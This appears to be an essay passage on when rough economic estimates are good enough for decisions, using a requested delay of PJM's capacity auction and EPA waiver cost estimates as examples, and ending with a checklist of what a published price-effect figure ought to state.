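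Federal regulators can't wait to decide whether to delay PJM's next capacity auction. PJM plans to hold it on December 9, 2026, and consumer advocates from five states have taken their request for a delay to the regulators, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM answers that price caps already protect customers and that a delay would be disruptive. The market monitor estimated that data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the previous auction, and even half that amount is more than $3 billion. The case for a delay therefore depends less on the exact amount than on how many of the expected data centers will open and how much harm a delay would do.

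A rough estimate is good enough when every plausible value leads to the same decision, and relying on one is safer when the decision is easy to reverse. But it has to estimate the quantity the decision depends on. EPA couldn't have used Mitchell's 70 to 75 percent to predict the effect of a one-year waiver, even if the figure was exactly correct. Babcock's 58 cents was an estimate of that effect, so it would have been useful to EPA even if it was wrong by half.

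Readers can judge whether a published figure suits their decision if it states:

- which price it explains, where, and between which dates
- whether a percentage is a price effect or a share of the increase
- what the comparison removes, and whether that demand would go somewhere else
- how much time sellers and other buyers have to adjust
- whether it includes reactions such as stockpiling and export bans, and whether it overlaps with estimates for other causes
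- the range of plausible values, and which uncertainties the range leaves out
- who receives the extra money that buyers pay
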